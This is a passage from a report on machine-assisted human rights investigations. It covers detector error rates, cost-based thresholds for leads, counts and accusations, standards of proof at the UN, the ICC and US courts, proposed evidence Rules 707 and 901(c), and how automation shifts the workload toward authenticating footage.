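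Each round of retraining needs fresh test labels. If a team finds missed videos in a sample, adds them to the training data and tests the new detector on the same sample, the test will overstate the detector's accuracy. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even knowing whether a model passed a test can influence the design of the next model. The team could draw one large random sample at the start, divide it into sealed batches and open a new batch for each version. It should keep copies of the same clip in the same batch, for the same reason that messages from one conversation should stay together (see the second section).

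A new version can also make errors that the old one didn't. Before adopting it, the team can run it on all the videos that reviewers have already confirmed and look at any it no longer flags. The reviewers' labels should stay in place until a person changes them. HRDAG generally divides its work into small, self-documenting tasks, which makes it easier to find the step that caused such a problem and to test whether that step's results are correct.

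### Correcting a published finding

An error can spread after publication. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Police Records Access Project*, lawyers use the California database to examine officers' histories, and one public defender found a sheriff's deputy who had taken part in a beating that led to a large settlement. Reporters and bereaved families use it too. If the database linked the wrong officer to a case, correcting the web page would not correct a court filing that had already relied on the error.

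The project has a feedback link and tells users to check the original documents before drawing conclusions, partly because people in the files may share a name. Bellingcat's *Police Records Access Project*, a guide for online investigators, notes that the database is updated every 24 hours with newly available records. The same search may therefore return different results later, so anyone who cites a result should record the date and save a copy.

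When an organisation changes a published report, it needs to tell readers clearly what changed, not only that the report was updated. Suppose it had published the misdated video from the third section as evidence of an attack on 21 June. In a useful notice, it would identify the finding, explain that the footage dates from December or earlier, and say whether other evidence still supports a June attack. If the report counted 12 attacks in June and this video was the only evidence for one of them, the organisation would also correct the count to 11.

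The organisation should give the corrected report a new version number and date, and keep the old version available so that people can see what changed. If the old version exposes a witness or victim, the organisation should remove it from public view and store it securely. Dated notes can also clear up small discrepancies, such as the two totals Human Rights Watch gives for its body-camera footage from Rio.

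Few people return to a report to look for corrections, so the organisation should also alert those it knows have relied on the finding. It can do this only if it has kept a list of the prosecutors, lawyers, UN investigators and sanctions officials it sent the material to. It should send the alert as soon as it has confirmed the error, even if it is still working out the consequences, because a court may be about to hear the evidence. A prosecutor may also have to pass the correction on to the defence.

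The team must then check whether the same mistake affected anything else. It can use its log to find other videos from the same uploader and other dates that the same reviewer accepted from captions. If several of those are also wrong, a single correction notice is not enough, and the team should draw a new random sample of its published findings to estimate how many more need correcting.

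## What error rate is acceptable when a report may be used for accountability?

The acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the result and who suffers if it is wrong. A team choosing which videos to watch can accept eleven false flags in twelve, because each one takes only a few minutes to check. The same rate would be indefensible in a list of people accused of murder. Courts and UN inquiries set no numerical limit on errors, but they require a certain degree of conviction before they accept a claim.

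### Who an error harms

Investigators can use a machine-assisted result as a lead, as part of a count or pattern, as published evidence of a specific incident, or as part of an accusation against a named person.

When a model's output is used only as a lead, a false flag wastes a reviewer's time and may make someone watch distressing footage unnecessarily. A miss is usually worse, because reviewers may never open the video again, and the people in it lose a chance of an investigation.

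In a count, the balance between wrong inclusions and omissions matters more than the number of mistakes. A report that includes 50 undamaged buildings and leaves out 50 damaged ones has the right total. If one kind of mistake is more common than the other, the report misstates the scale of the abuse, and if the mistakes mostly concern one side's attacks, it can blame the wrong army. People in an undercounted district may also receive less aid or compensation.

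A false report of a specific incident, such as a cluster bomb hitting a school, hurts the victims of other attacks as well as the organisation, because a government that disproves one claim can use the error to dismiss the rest. Leaving out a true incident denies its victims public recognition, but the organisation can still report the incident later if better evidence turns up.

A person who is falsely accused can lose their savings, freedom or life, and the accusation may end the search for whoever was responsible. If investigators miss a perpetrator, the victims get no justice and that person may commit further crimes.

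Missed evidence can also harm the accused. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, requires the prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. A detector trained to find soldiers firing at a crowd may not flag a video of their commander ordering them to stop. Investigators therefore need to search separately for evidence in a person's favour before accusing them.

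### A rule for weighing the two errors

Suppose that, on all the evidence, a claim has a probability p of being true. C_FP is the cost of treating a false claim as true (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of setting aside a true one (a false negative, or miss). A team that treats the claim as true will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it sets the claim aside, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Treating the claim as true is the cheaper choice when

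(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a massacre. The costs in this table are invented:

| Use | Cost of a false claim | Cost of a miss | Treat as true above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 | 50 | 1/51, or 2.0% |
| Published incident | 5 | 1 | 5/6, or 83.3% |
| Accusation | 20 | 1 | 20/21, or 95.2% |

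For a lead, "treating the claim as true" only means watching the video. The average flag in the invented archive has an 8.3% chance of being right, so the video is well worth watching. Among the 20,000 unflagged videos with the highest scores, 80 are relevant, or 0.4%. Watching all 20,000 would make sense only if missing a relevant video were at least 249 times as bad as watching an irrelevant one. Watching every unflagged video in the archive would make sense only if it were nearly 9,900 times as bad. The team should still review a sample of the unflagged videos to estimate recall.

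An accusation needs a probability above 95.2% of being true. The probability that a video in the invented archive even shows the munition is 89% after two independent reviewers have accepted it.

Investigators can often keep investigating instead of making or dropping an accusation. Suppose an accusation is 90% likely to be true, and making a false accusation is 20 times as bad as dropping a true one. Making it has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and dropping it has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Dropping it is better than making it, but another interview is better still if it would settle the question and its burden is below 0.9 on the same scale. Further work is most valuable near the threshold, where making and dropping the accusation are about equally bad.

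The rule does not suit counts, because a total can be right even when some items are mislabelled. It also depends on a realistic value for p. A detector's score cannot be used as that value, because it cannot reflect a false caption or a staged scene.

### Who sets the costs

The formula does not determine how harmful each kind of error is, and people often make that judgement without noticing. A developer who sets a default threshold has decided how many misses are as harmful as one false flag. An analyst can infer a team's judgement from its decisions. A team that publishes claims with an 89% chance of being true must think that a false claim is at most about eight times as harmful as a miss, because 0.89 ÷ 0.11 is about 8.

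Reasonable people will disagree about the ratio. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. Someone who thinks a false accusation is 50 times worse than a miss would want 98%. The disagreement matters much less for leads. Whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as a wasted review, the threshold is below 5%, and the average flag in the invented archive is worth watching.

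Survivors and the people they might accuse have the most to lose, but usually neither group takes part in the decision. An organisation's own interests may also make it too cautious, because a false claim damages its reputation and nobody notices a miss, or too bold, because a striking accusation attracts attention and money. The team can reduce this problem by consulting survivors' representatives and a defence lawyer, and by writing down the relative weight it gives to false claims and misses before it sees any results. It cannot set these weights for a court, where treaties, legislation and earlier judgments have already settled how much certainty a conviction requires.

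### How errors accumulate

A long list of incidents will probably contain mistakes even if each entry is very reliable. Suppose a report lists 250 incidents, each entry has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. On average, 250 × 0.02 = 5 entries would be wrong, and the chance that every entry is right would be 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. For a 95% chance that the whole list is right, the error rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one entry in 4,900.

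Five errors among 250 incidents hardly change the total, but they matter a great deal to anyone blamed for one of those five. An opposing lawyer who rechecks 50 incidents chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one error. The discovery will do less damage if the organisation has already published an estimate of about five errors than if it presented all 250 incidents as certain.

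Errors are not always independent. In the Rio investigation, which counted a similar number of camera obstructions, one fault in synchronising the recordings could have affected many incidents at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a fault that makes all 250 incidents wrong, and no other source of error. The expected number of wrong incidents is still five, but the list is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. Rechecking a few incidents would expose that fault, but would probably miss five errors scattered through the list.

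Errors also accumulate within a single accusation. To blame a commander for an attack, investigators may have to establish that the video is authentic, that it shows the munition, that the place and date are right, that a particular unit fired, and that this person commanded the unit that day. If each step is 98% certain and the errors are independent, the whole accusation is about 90% certain. To reach 95.2%, each step would have to be about 99% certain.

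### When the errors favour one side

A low average error rate offers little protection if the errors fall unevenly. Milaninia (2021), in *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics*, warns that models are highly susceptible to common human biases and can therefore give a distorted picture of the facts. Some of this bias enters the material before anyone runs a model, and the article draws on research about who owns smartphones, which languages people use online and how reporting affects conflict data.

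Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks. Residents of the richer district film 80 of them, and residents of the poorer one film 20. A detector with 90% recall in both places finds 72 attacks in one district and 18 in the other, so the richer district appears to have suffered four times as much. A perfect detector would find 80 and 20, the same misleading ratio. Sexual violence is even harder to measure this way, because many victims do not report it and people seldom film it, so a video search could make it look rare in a war where it was common.

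Such distortions can affect a verdict because judges sometimes infer a plan or an intention from a pattern. Milaninia cites a 2014 ruling in which appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the inference that a "discernible pattern" of forcible transfers was evidence of a common plan to displace Kosovo's Albanian population. If software finds attacks on one group more easily than attacks on another, some of the apparent pattern may come from the search. A prosecutor relying on a machine-assisted pattern should therefore have a separate estimate of recall for each group and an explanation of which places and people the archive leaves out.

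### Standards of proof at the UN and the ICC

A standard of proof is how convinced a court or fact-finding body must be before it accepts a factual claim. UN inquiries can choose their own standard. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) examined reports UN missions had published since 2015 and found that all used "reasonable grounds to believe". The mission on Libya explained in 2016 that it accepted an incident if the information fitted the other material it had gathered and a "reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" would think the incident had happened.

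Missions also distinguish between primary sources, such as their own interviews with witnesses, and secondary sources, which can include information from NGOs. Under the approach Ali and colleagues describe, a mission cannot base a finding on secondary sources alone, so an NGO's statement that it found a banned munition in 912 videos would not be enough by itself. The NGO can help much more by handing over the videos, because missions have sometimes treated videos as primary information. They have mostly treated satellite images as primary too.

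At the ICC, the standard rises as the consequences for the suspect become more serious.

| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| Open an investigation | A reasonable basis to proceed |
| Issue an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime |
| Send the case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe the person committed the crime |
| Convict | Beyond reasonable doubt |

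Judges can apply the wrong standard of proof. In 2009 a panel of ICC judges refused to include genocide in the arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeals judges reversed the decision in 2010. They held that the panel had in effect demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is necessary only for a conviction.

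Evidence strong enough for an arrest warrant can be too weak for a conviction. In 2017 the ICC issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on social media videos that appeared to show executions. He died in 2021 without standing trial, so no court decided whether the videos could support a conviction.

### How the ICC treats contested evidence

The ICC has no fixed test that evidence must pass before judges will look at it. Under the Rome Statute, they may consider an item's relevance, its probative value (how much it helps to prove something) and any unfairness it could cause. The court's rules let them assess all evidence freely and bar them from making corroboration a legal requirement. In many trials, the judges do not rule on each item when it is submitted, but weigh it with all the other evidence when they decide the case.

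A detector's error rate is therefore more likely to affect how much weight judges give an item than whether they consider it. They may weigh it years after the search, when the software no longer exists and the reviewers have left. If an investigator cannot then explain how the team found and checked a video, the video may lose much of its value as evidence, even if the judges do not exclude it.

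Judges at the International Criminal Court must exclude evidence obtained by violating the Rome Statute or internationally recognised human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. This rule can require them to exclude accurate evidence. For example, a model might sort messages from an illegally seized phone without error, and the court could still refuse to use them.

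### Why an error rate is not a standard of proof

A detector with a 1% false positive rate does not provide 99% proof of anything. The effect of a flag depends on what else investigators know:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

For the invented detector, recall divided by the false positive rate is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a video shows the munition by 90. For a random video in the archive, those odds start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises the probability to 8.3%. Now suppose a reliable witness has described the attack, and investigators already think there is an even chance that a particular video shows the munition. A flag from the same detector, with the same error rates, raises the probability to about 98.9%, provided that the witness and the detector are not both reacting to the same misleading feature.

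Even a very high probability may not be enough to convict someone. In a hypothetical case, 100 soldiers enter a village, 97 take part in a massacre and three refuse. A genuine video shows this but does not show any faces. Each soldier is 97% likely to have taken part, which is above the 20/21 threshold for an accusation. Yet a court that convicted one soldier on this evidence alone would have to convict all 100, including the three who refused. Philosophers and lawyers call this a proof paradox. One common response is that a conviction needs evidence about the particular person, such as a witness who saw him fire. The cost rule does not require such evidence, because it uses only the probability.

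An error rate describes how a method performs on many items, while a standard of proof applies to one claim and all the evidence about it. If a specialist has identified a munition in a video by its serial number, a detector's average precision adds almost no information about that video. Judges also do not usually define "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage, so a figure of 95% or 99% cannot establish that a system meets it.

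### Error rates in American courts

American federal courts ask about error rates more directly. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to assess whether an expert's method was reliable before admitting the expert's testimony. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The court called this inquiry flexible and did not set a maximum error rate.

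The factor is harder to apply than it sounds because the invented archive has several correct error rates. The detector wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant videos and misses 10% of relevant ones, and 92% of the videos it flags are irrelevant. After two independent reviewers have checked the flagged videos, 11% of those accepted are wrong. One lawyer could accurately quote 1% and the other 92%. If the disputed claim is that the accepted videos show the munition, the most useful figure is 11%, because it covers both the detector and the reviewers.

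Some state courts use the older Frye standard, which depends on general acceptance among specialists. According to the Visual Evidence Lab, the results can be uneven. In 2024, a Washington State judge applied Frye and barred an AI-enhanced video. In Florida in 2023, a criminal retrial ended in a conviction that owed much to a recording enhanced with AI, and nobody there raised Frye or Daubert.

### Proposed Rule 707

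Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which covers expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on a model's output, but it may not apply when a witness without expertise simply repeats that output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), which presents an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

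A committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Law360 reported that the original version applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without experts. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

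The committee decided in May 2026 not to move the rule forward for now, as its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Public comments were mixed, and most commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased tests could show that a system was reliable.

The committee then revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. The draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests and studies that indicate a low error rate, but the draft does not define "low".

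The rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

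Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. Some of this evidence would still be admitted, because courts already allow many exceptions to the rule. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. Whichever approach prevails, an NGO that expects its work to reach an American court would be wise to have someone available to explain the system and its errors.

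### Who has to prove that a recording is genuine

In an American federal court, a party offering a recording normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted, but not proposed, a stricter procedure for suspected deepfakes. Under draft Rule 901(c), a person who calls a video an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence that could support that conclusion. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the video was more likely genuine than not. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a good fake could deceive the witness too.

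The committee has seen little need for the change so far. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey said that somebody had challenged a recording or photograph before them as a deepfake, according to Brinsa. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. ICC judges generally consider doubts about authenticity as part of their overall assessment, as in the *Al Hassan* case described earlier.

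### The case for a numerical ceiling

Some people would prefer a fixed limit, for example that organisations should publish machine-assisted findings only if they can show that fewer than 2% are wrong. A limit is easy to understand, and a team that commits to one in advance cannot quietly relax it when an exciting result does not meet it. It would also make different organisations' work easier to compare.

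However, a ceiling on false claims can encourage misses. A team can meet it by publishing only the clearest cases, which are usually daytime attacks in places where many people have good phones. A team can also meet it by testing its system on easy material. A second ceiling on misses would prevent some of this, but the previous section showed that proving high recall in a large archive may take tens of thousands of checks.

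Even the 2% limit would take a lot of work to satisfy. By the rule of three, a specialist would have to check about 150 random findings and find no errors. At half an hour each, this would take 75 hours. A group with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would still fail that test almost four times in five. To pass reliably, it would have to check far more findings or be much more accurate than the limit requires.

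A large international organisation may have the resources for strict verification, but a few volunteers in a besieged town probably do not, and they may have the only footage of an attack. The Visual Evidence Lab warns of a similar problem in court: if juries come to expect more proof that genuine recordings are real, trials will take longer and cost more, which could overburden parties with fewer resources. Strict demands can therefore create the kind of bias that concerns Milaninia, because the record would depend on which victims had well-funded allies.

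These objections rule out a universal maximum error rate. A team can still set a limit for its own project based on the intended use, and publish both the limit and the error rate it measured.

### Disclosure without a fixed limit

The alternative to a strict limit is to let organisations publish at any error rate if they explain it fully. This suits the ICC, whose judges weigh evidence individually, and it allows for the different standards that a lead and an accusation need. A small group can also meet this requirement honestly by writing, for example, "We checked 40 videos and could not test for misses." That disclosure is useful even though the group would fail any strict limit.

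Disclosure is much less useful to someone who cannot act on it. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, representing defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Cost was one of the main barriers to using AI tools, and one lawyer could not afford a standard legal database. Participants saw the most promise in using AI to go through large amounts of digital evidence, a task a defence team would also need help with to challenge a machine-assisted investigation. Even if a prosecutor discloses error rates and the model's settings, such a team may have nobody who can test them. Funding an independent expert would help the accused more than disclosing further statistics.

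Disclosing the error rate does not make an unreliable claim acceptable. A report that names 20 people as torturers should not be published if about five of them are probably innocent, even if it discloses this.

### Machine output only as a lead

Under the strictest approach, investigators use software to find material but establish every fact without relying on the software. For a single incident, the detector's false positive rate hardly matters once a specialist has identified the munition and others have established where and when someone filmed it. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum's argument against using generative AI in work that must be replicable, described earlier, also supports this approach.

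Investigators may treat a match as evidence even when it is labelled only as a lead. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after facial recognition software linked his driving licence photograph to security footage. The match report included a warning that the match was only an investigative lead. After receiving it, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft, and she picked out Williams. Her choice appeared to confirm the software's match but was based on the same poor images.

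The approach also cannot correct for incidents the software misses. Even if people verify every published incident perfectly, the software has influenced which incidents they saw. The approach does not work for large counts either, because nobody can inspect every building in a country. A claim that 2,000 buildings were damaged may have to rest on a model's count, corrected using human-checked samples and given with a margin of error.

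The best policy therefore depends on the kind of claim. For a claim about a named person or a specific incident, software should supply only leads, and investigators should be able to prove the claim without it. For a count, they should publish a corrected estimate and its uncertainty. In both cases they should disclose how they searched, because readers can't otherwise judge what the search may have missed.

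### What a methods section should disclose

The draft note to Rule 707 is a useful starting point even if the rule never takes effect. Under it, judges would usually consider whether the training data represented the people in the case, whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, what records the system kept, whether others could reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators had access. Human rights investigators also need to explain the human review and the gaps in their archive. A good methods section covers:

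- the material searched, including its sources, dates, languages and known gaps
- the definition of a hit and any changes to it during the search
- the model, its version, its settings and the threshold
- the test material, how closely it resembled the archive, and who chose the correct labels
- the numbers of items flagged, reviewed, accepted, rejected and left unresolved
- the reviewers' relevant expertise and languages, and whether they could see the model's score or each other's decisions
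- precision and recall with their margins of error, separately for any groups that the report compares
- how investigators authenticated the items and corroborated each type of finding
- the expected number of errors in any published list
- the target for errors, who set it and when
- what the organisation is withholding, and why

Much of this can fit into a short paragraph, from which readers would learn more than from the words "AI and expert review". For the invented archive, the team could write that its detector flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 videos and that two reviewers, independently and without seeing the scores, both accepted 912. A specialist confirmed 178 of a random 200 of these, so about 11% of the accepted videos are probably wrong, with a plausible range of 7% to 16%. The specialist found no munitions in 3,000 random unflagged videos, but the detector could still have missed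 up to about 989 videos that show them.

Publishing some details could put people in danger, since a description of a video's source may be enough for an armed group to identify the person who filmed it. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, a United Nations guide for its investigators, classifies all interview reports as "strictly confidential" and extends confidentiality to the information people provide as well as their names. An organisation can publish its error rates without identifying any source, because they are aggregate figures. It can keep the item-by-item log in a restricted file and, if its sources have agreed, give a court access to it under protective conditions.

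## How does the verification workload change as automation grows?

As software takes over more of the search, people spend less time looking for material and more time checking whether it is authentic. The total workload falls, but by a smaller percentage than viewing time. In the hypothetical archive, the detector cuts viewing time by about 99% and total work by about 89%. Even a perfect detector would not reduce the total any further.

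### Counting the hours

A team can estimate its workload by adding up four kinds of work:

hours = (flags × minutes per review ÷ 60) + (accepted items × hours per authentication) + audit hours + upkeep hours

Audit hours cover the random samples described in the sixth section. Upkeep means labelling new examples, retraining the model and testing each new version.

Suppose it takes two minutes to watch a video in the invented archive and four hours to authenticate one. Watching all million videos would take 33,333 hours, or about 20 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. Reviewing the detector's 10,890 flags takes 363 hours, about nine weeks. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they accept the 900 true flags, and authenticating those takes 3,600 hours. Authentication is now the step that limits how quickly the team can produce findings.

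The other two terms are smaller. Checking 3,000 unflagged videos and 200 accepted ones takes about 107 hours at two minutes each. If upkeep takes another 200 hours, the total is about 4,270 hours, and authentication makes up 84% of it.

The next table leaves out audits and upkeep and again assumes that people make no mistakes.

| Invented example | Flags | Hours of viewing | Hours of authentication | Relevant videos missed |
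|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, watch everything | – | 33,333 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Usual threshold | 10,890 | 363 | 3,600 | 100 |
| Stricter threshold | 2,798 | 93 | 3,200 | 200 |
| Perfect detector | 1,000 | 33 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Archive ten times larger, same base rate | 108,900 | 3,630 | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| Archive ten times larger, no more relevant videos | 100,890 | 3,363 | 3,600 | 100 |

The stricter threshold has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. It saves 270 hours of viewing but misses 100 more relevant videos than the usual threshold. Finding each of those videos at the usual threshold takes about 2.7 hours of review, less than the four hours needed to authenticate it, so tightening the threshold is a poor way to save time here. It also saves 400 hours of authentication, but only because reviewers never see those 100 videos.

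A perfect detector would increase the total from 3,963 hours to 4,033 because it would find 100 more videos to authenticate. The extra videos would help the investigation, but a manager who bought the software to save staff time might not expect the added work.

If the archive grows tenfold and the new material is as relevant as the old, authentication takes 36,000 hours, or about 21 years for one person. If the new material is all irrelevant, only the viewing time increases. Archives can grow very quickly because software collects material too. The Syrian Archive automatically gathered videos from social media every day and held 3,314,265 items by January 2020, according to Nesta. At four hours each, authenticating them all would take one person nearly 8,000 years, so an organisation of any normal size can authenticate only the items it intends to use.

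Reviewers' mistakes also add to the bottleneck. In the fifth section's example, a single reviewer accepted 1,854 videos, more than half of them wrongly. Authenticating them at four hours each would take 7,416 hours. A second reviewer could cut the list to 912 videos in 62 hours, reducing authentication to 3,648 hours, but would wrongly reject 43 true videos. The real saving would also be smaller, since an investigator would probably recognize a wrongly accepted object, such as a gas cylinder, long before the four hours were up.

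### Is four hours realistic?

The time needed to authenticate an item varies widely, but one recent case suggests that four hours of work is a reasonable assumption. After an attack on a primary school in southern Iran, Human Rights Watch's eight-person digital investigations team spent about a week verifying scores of videos and photographs, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026). If all eight had worked 40 hours on nothing else, and there were 80 items, each would have taken an average of four hours. Those hours also included comparing satellite images from the past 25 years.

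Items from the same event share landmarks and weather, so the first usually takes the longest to verify. If the 900 true flags show 300 attacks, and the first video of each attack takes four hours while every other one takes an hour, the total falls to 1,800 hours.

Teams can also set copies aside before verification. Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff (2026) describe in *Symposium on Visual Investigations* how researchers did this with the Bangladesh Protest Archive, which holds more than 10,000 images and videos of the 2024 uprising against Sheikh Hasina's government. They used VSIN, an AI platform Issacharoff created, to group copies of a video, including shortened or degraded ones. VSIN proposes an "original" based on length and quality, which a researcher then confirms. If 40 of the 900 true flags were copies of one clip, grouping them would save up to 156 hours. But the longest and sharpest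 copy is not always the first one posted, so investigators should keep the others.

### What organisations report

UPR Info, a Geneva NGO, keeps a database of recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records and make up to 8,000 recommendations a year. HURIDOCS helped to automate the database, which sorts the recommendations by topic. Updating it used to take UPR Info's staff two to three months and now takes one week, according to HURIDOCS's *By using machine learning, human rights organisations can better curate large information*. HURIDOCS has repeatedly published this time saving since 2021.

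Danciu (2021), in *Unlocking human rights information with machine learning*, gave the same figure and described curation as 13 times faster, which matches the upper end of the range, since three months is about 13 weeks. Danciu had helped train the models during a Google fellowship and sat on HURIDOCS's board. A later HURIDOCS leaflet, *Machine learning for accessible human rights information*, quotes Danciu on the one-week figure but puts the general saving at "up to 10 times". All these figures come from people involved in making the software, not from an outside evaluation.

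The week that HURIDOCS reports for an update probably includes checking, because UPR Info's staff must accept or reject each suggestion, but HURIDOCS does not say how much of the week checking takes. If an update covered a full year's 8,000 recommendations, one person working 40 hours would have 18 seconds for each. That may be enough time to check the topic of a short recommendation, but little else.

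Booyzen and Piles González report in *Uwazi’s AI-powered Metadata Extractor* that UPR Info once needed about three months to process 228 documents by hand, and that processing 30,267 recommendations with machine learning took 43 hours. These figures are hard to compare because one document can contain hundreds of recommendations. The machine-learning run averaged about five seconds per recommendation, so the 43 hours are probably mostly computer time. Booyzen and Piles González write that people check the software's output, but they do not say whether the 43 hours include that work.

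These savings would not carry over to a video archive. HURIDOCS's *UPR Info is making human rights recommendations more accessible* explains that the software collects UPR documents from the UN human rights office's own website. Those documents therefore need almost no authentication, which is the largest part of the invented archive's workload.

Human Rights Watch had a more typical mixture of work in Burkina Faso, where the army, its allied militias and JNIM, an armed group linked to Al-Qaeda, have all killed civilians. Human Rights Watch's *None Can Run Away*, published in April 2026, describes software that processed 36,243 videos from the state broadcaster's YouTube channel and 2,476 posts from ChirpWire, a social network that JNIM uses. The software turned each item into text, using titles, descriptions, transcripts and any writing in the images. It kept the items that mentioned armed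 activity or the chain of command, and a language model extracted details from them, such as military units, names and ranks, for a searchable database.

The organisation says this let its researchers work at a scale that would otherwise have been impossible, but its description of the method gives neither an error rate nor the hours people spent checking. The material ran to thousands of hours, so the software clearly saved a great deal of viewing. But a filtering mistake would be hard to notice. If a bad transcript lost the words about an attack, the video would never enter the database, and no search there would find it.

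| Reported result | Who reports it | Does it include checking time? |
|---|---|---|
| UPR database update cut from two or three months to one week | HURIDOCS, which makes the software | Probably, but without a breakdown |
| 30,267 recommendations processed in 43 hours | Booyzen and Piles González, for HURIDOCS | Unclear, probably mostly computer time |
| Nearly 40,000 posts about Burkina Faso analysed | Human Rights Watch, which built and used the software | No hours reported |

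The rest of the Burkina Faso investigation still took a lot of human work. Human Rights Watch conducted 450 interviews between March 2023 and February 2026, matched footage to satellite images, and consulted forensic pathologists and arms experts. Its description of the posts also needs a correction, because the methodology section dates the start of the collection to 15 September 2022 and the appendix dates it to 15 September 2021. Anyone who searches the database for an officer's earlier career needs to know which date is right.

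### From searching to judging

In the invented archive, a detector cuts the share of time people spend looking for relevant videos from 89% to 9%, and they spend the other 91% on authentication. The remaining cases are also harder, because software can find a statement much faster than people can decide what it proves.

Human Rights Watch wanted to know who commanded the forces in northern Burkina Faso when soldiers killed civilians there in February 2023. A decree had appointed a captain to lead one of those forces in November 2022, but the researchers could confirm only that he was in the post by October 2023. They wrote that they could not tell whether he had taken command before the killings, and that he might be the same person as an officer of that name who later commanded another region. A database can bring these records together in seconds, but a person still has to judge whether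 they support an accusation.

An accurately extracted fact may also come from a party to the conflict. The software flagged a state news broadcast about Tchéfari 2, a military operation in December 2023. The broadcast helped the researchers identify the units and officers involved, but it did not establish what they did. The government called the operation a success, while witnesses described massacres, and Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the number of civilians killed at more than 400.

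Other doubtful cases depend on local knowledge. In the Bangladesh project, Google's Gemini model placed one video at a college because of a sign that only marked the turning for the college road. It placed an image in Fulbaria because a police box belonged to the Fulbaria Traffic Zone, although the box stood in Chankharpul, a different part of that zone. Someone from Dhaka could correct either mistake quickly, but a team that has never worked there might accept both because each has a readable sign to support it.

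The mix of staff therefore has to change. A team that saves 33,000 hours of viewing cannot move its viewers straight into geolocation, weapons analysis or statistics, because that work takes training. If it dismisses them and hires nobody else, the same few specialists will face a growing backlog of flagged material. Eight people working 1,700 hours each have 13,600 hours a year between them, and authenticating the hypothetical archive's 900 videos would take more than a quarter of that time.

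### When agents draft summaries and propose corroboration

A language-model agent is a system that can carry out several steps by itself, such as searching an archive, opening the results and writing a summary. It could take over part of the authentication work, but someone would have to check each sentence it writes.

Suppose an agent drafts a summary of each of the 900 videos, with 12 factual statements in each, and its searches cut authentication from four hours per video to three. That saves 900 hours. Checking the 10,800 statements against the source takes 540 hours at three minutes each, so the net saving is 360 hours. At six minutes each, checking takes 1,080 hours, and the team spends 180 hours more than it would have without the agent. If nobody checks the statements and 2% are wrong, 216 errors will remain.

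A team can reduce the checking by asking the agent for fewer statements and for the exact page or timestamp that supports each one. The team can also keep summaries as private notes and check only the sentences it wants to publish, as long as nobody later copies an unchecked summary into a report.

Summaries can also influence how people see the material. Eron and colleagues point out that an investigator may read a model's description before watching the video, and that its wording depends on the model's instructions. A model prompted to document a student uprising might label someone a protester, while one prompted to look for threats to public order might label the same person a rioter. They ask whether researchers should see the original first. The automation bias experiments and AI-drafted police reports described earlier are good reasons to do so, although it reduces the time saved.

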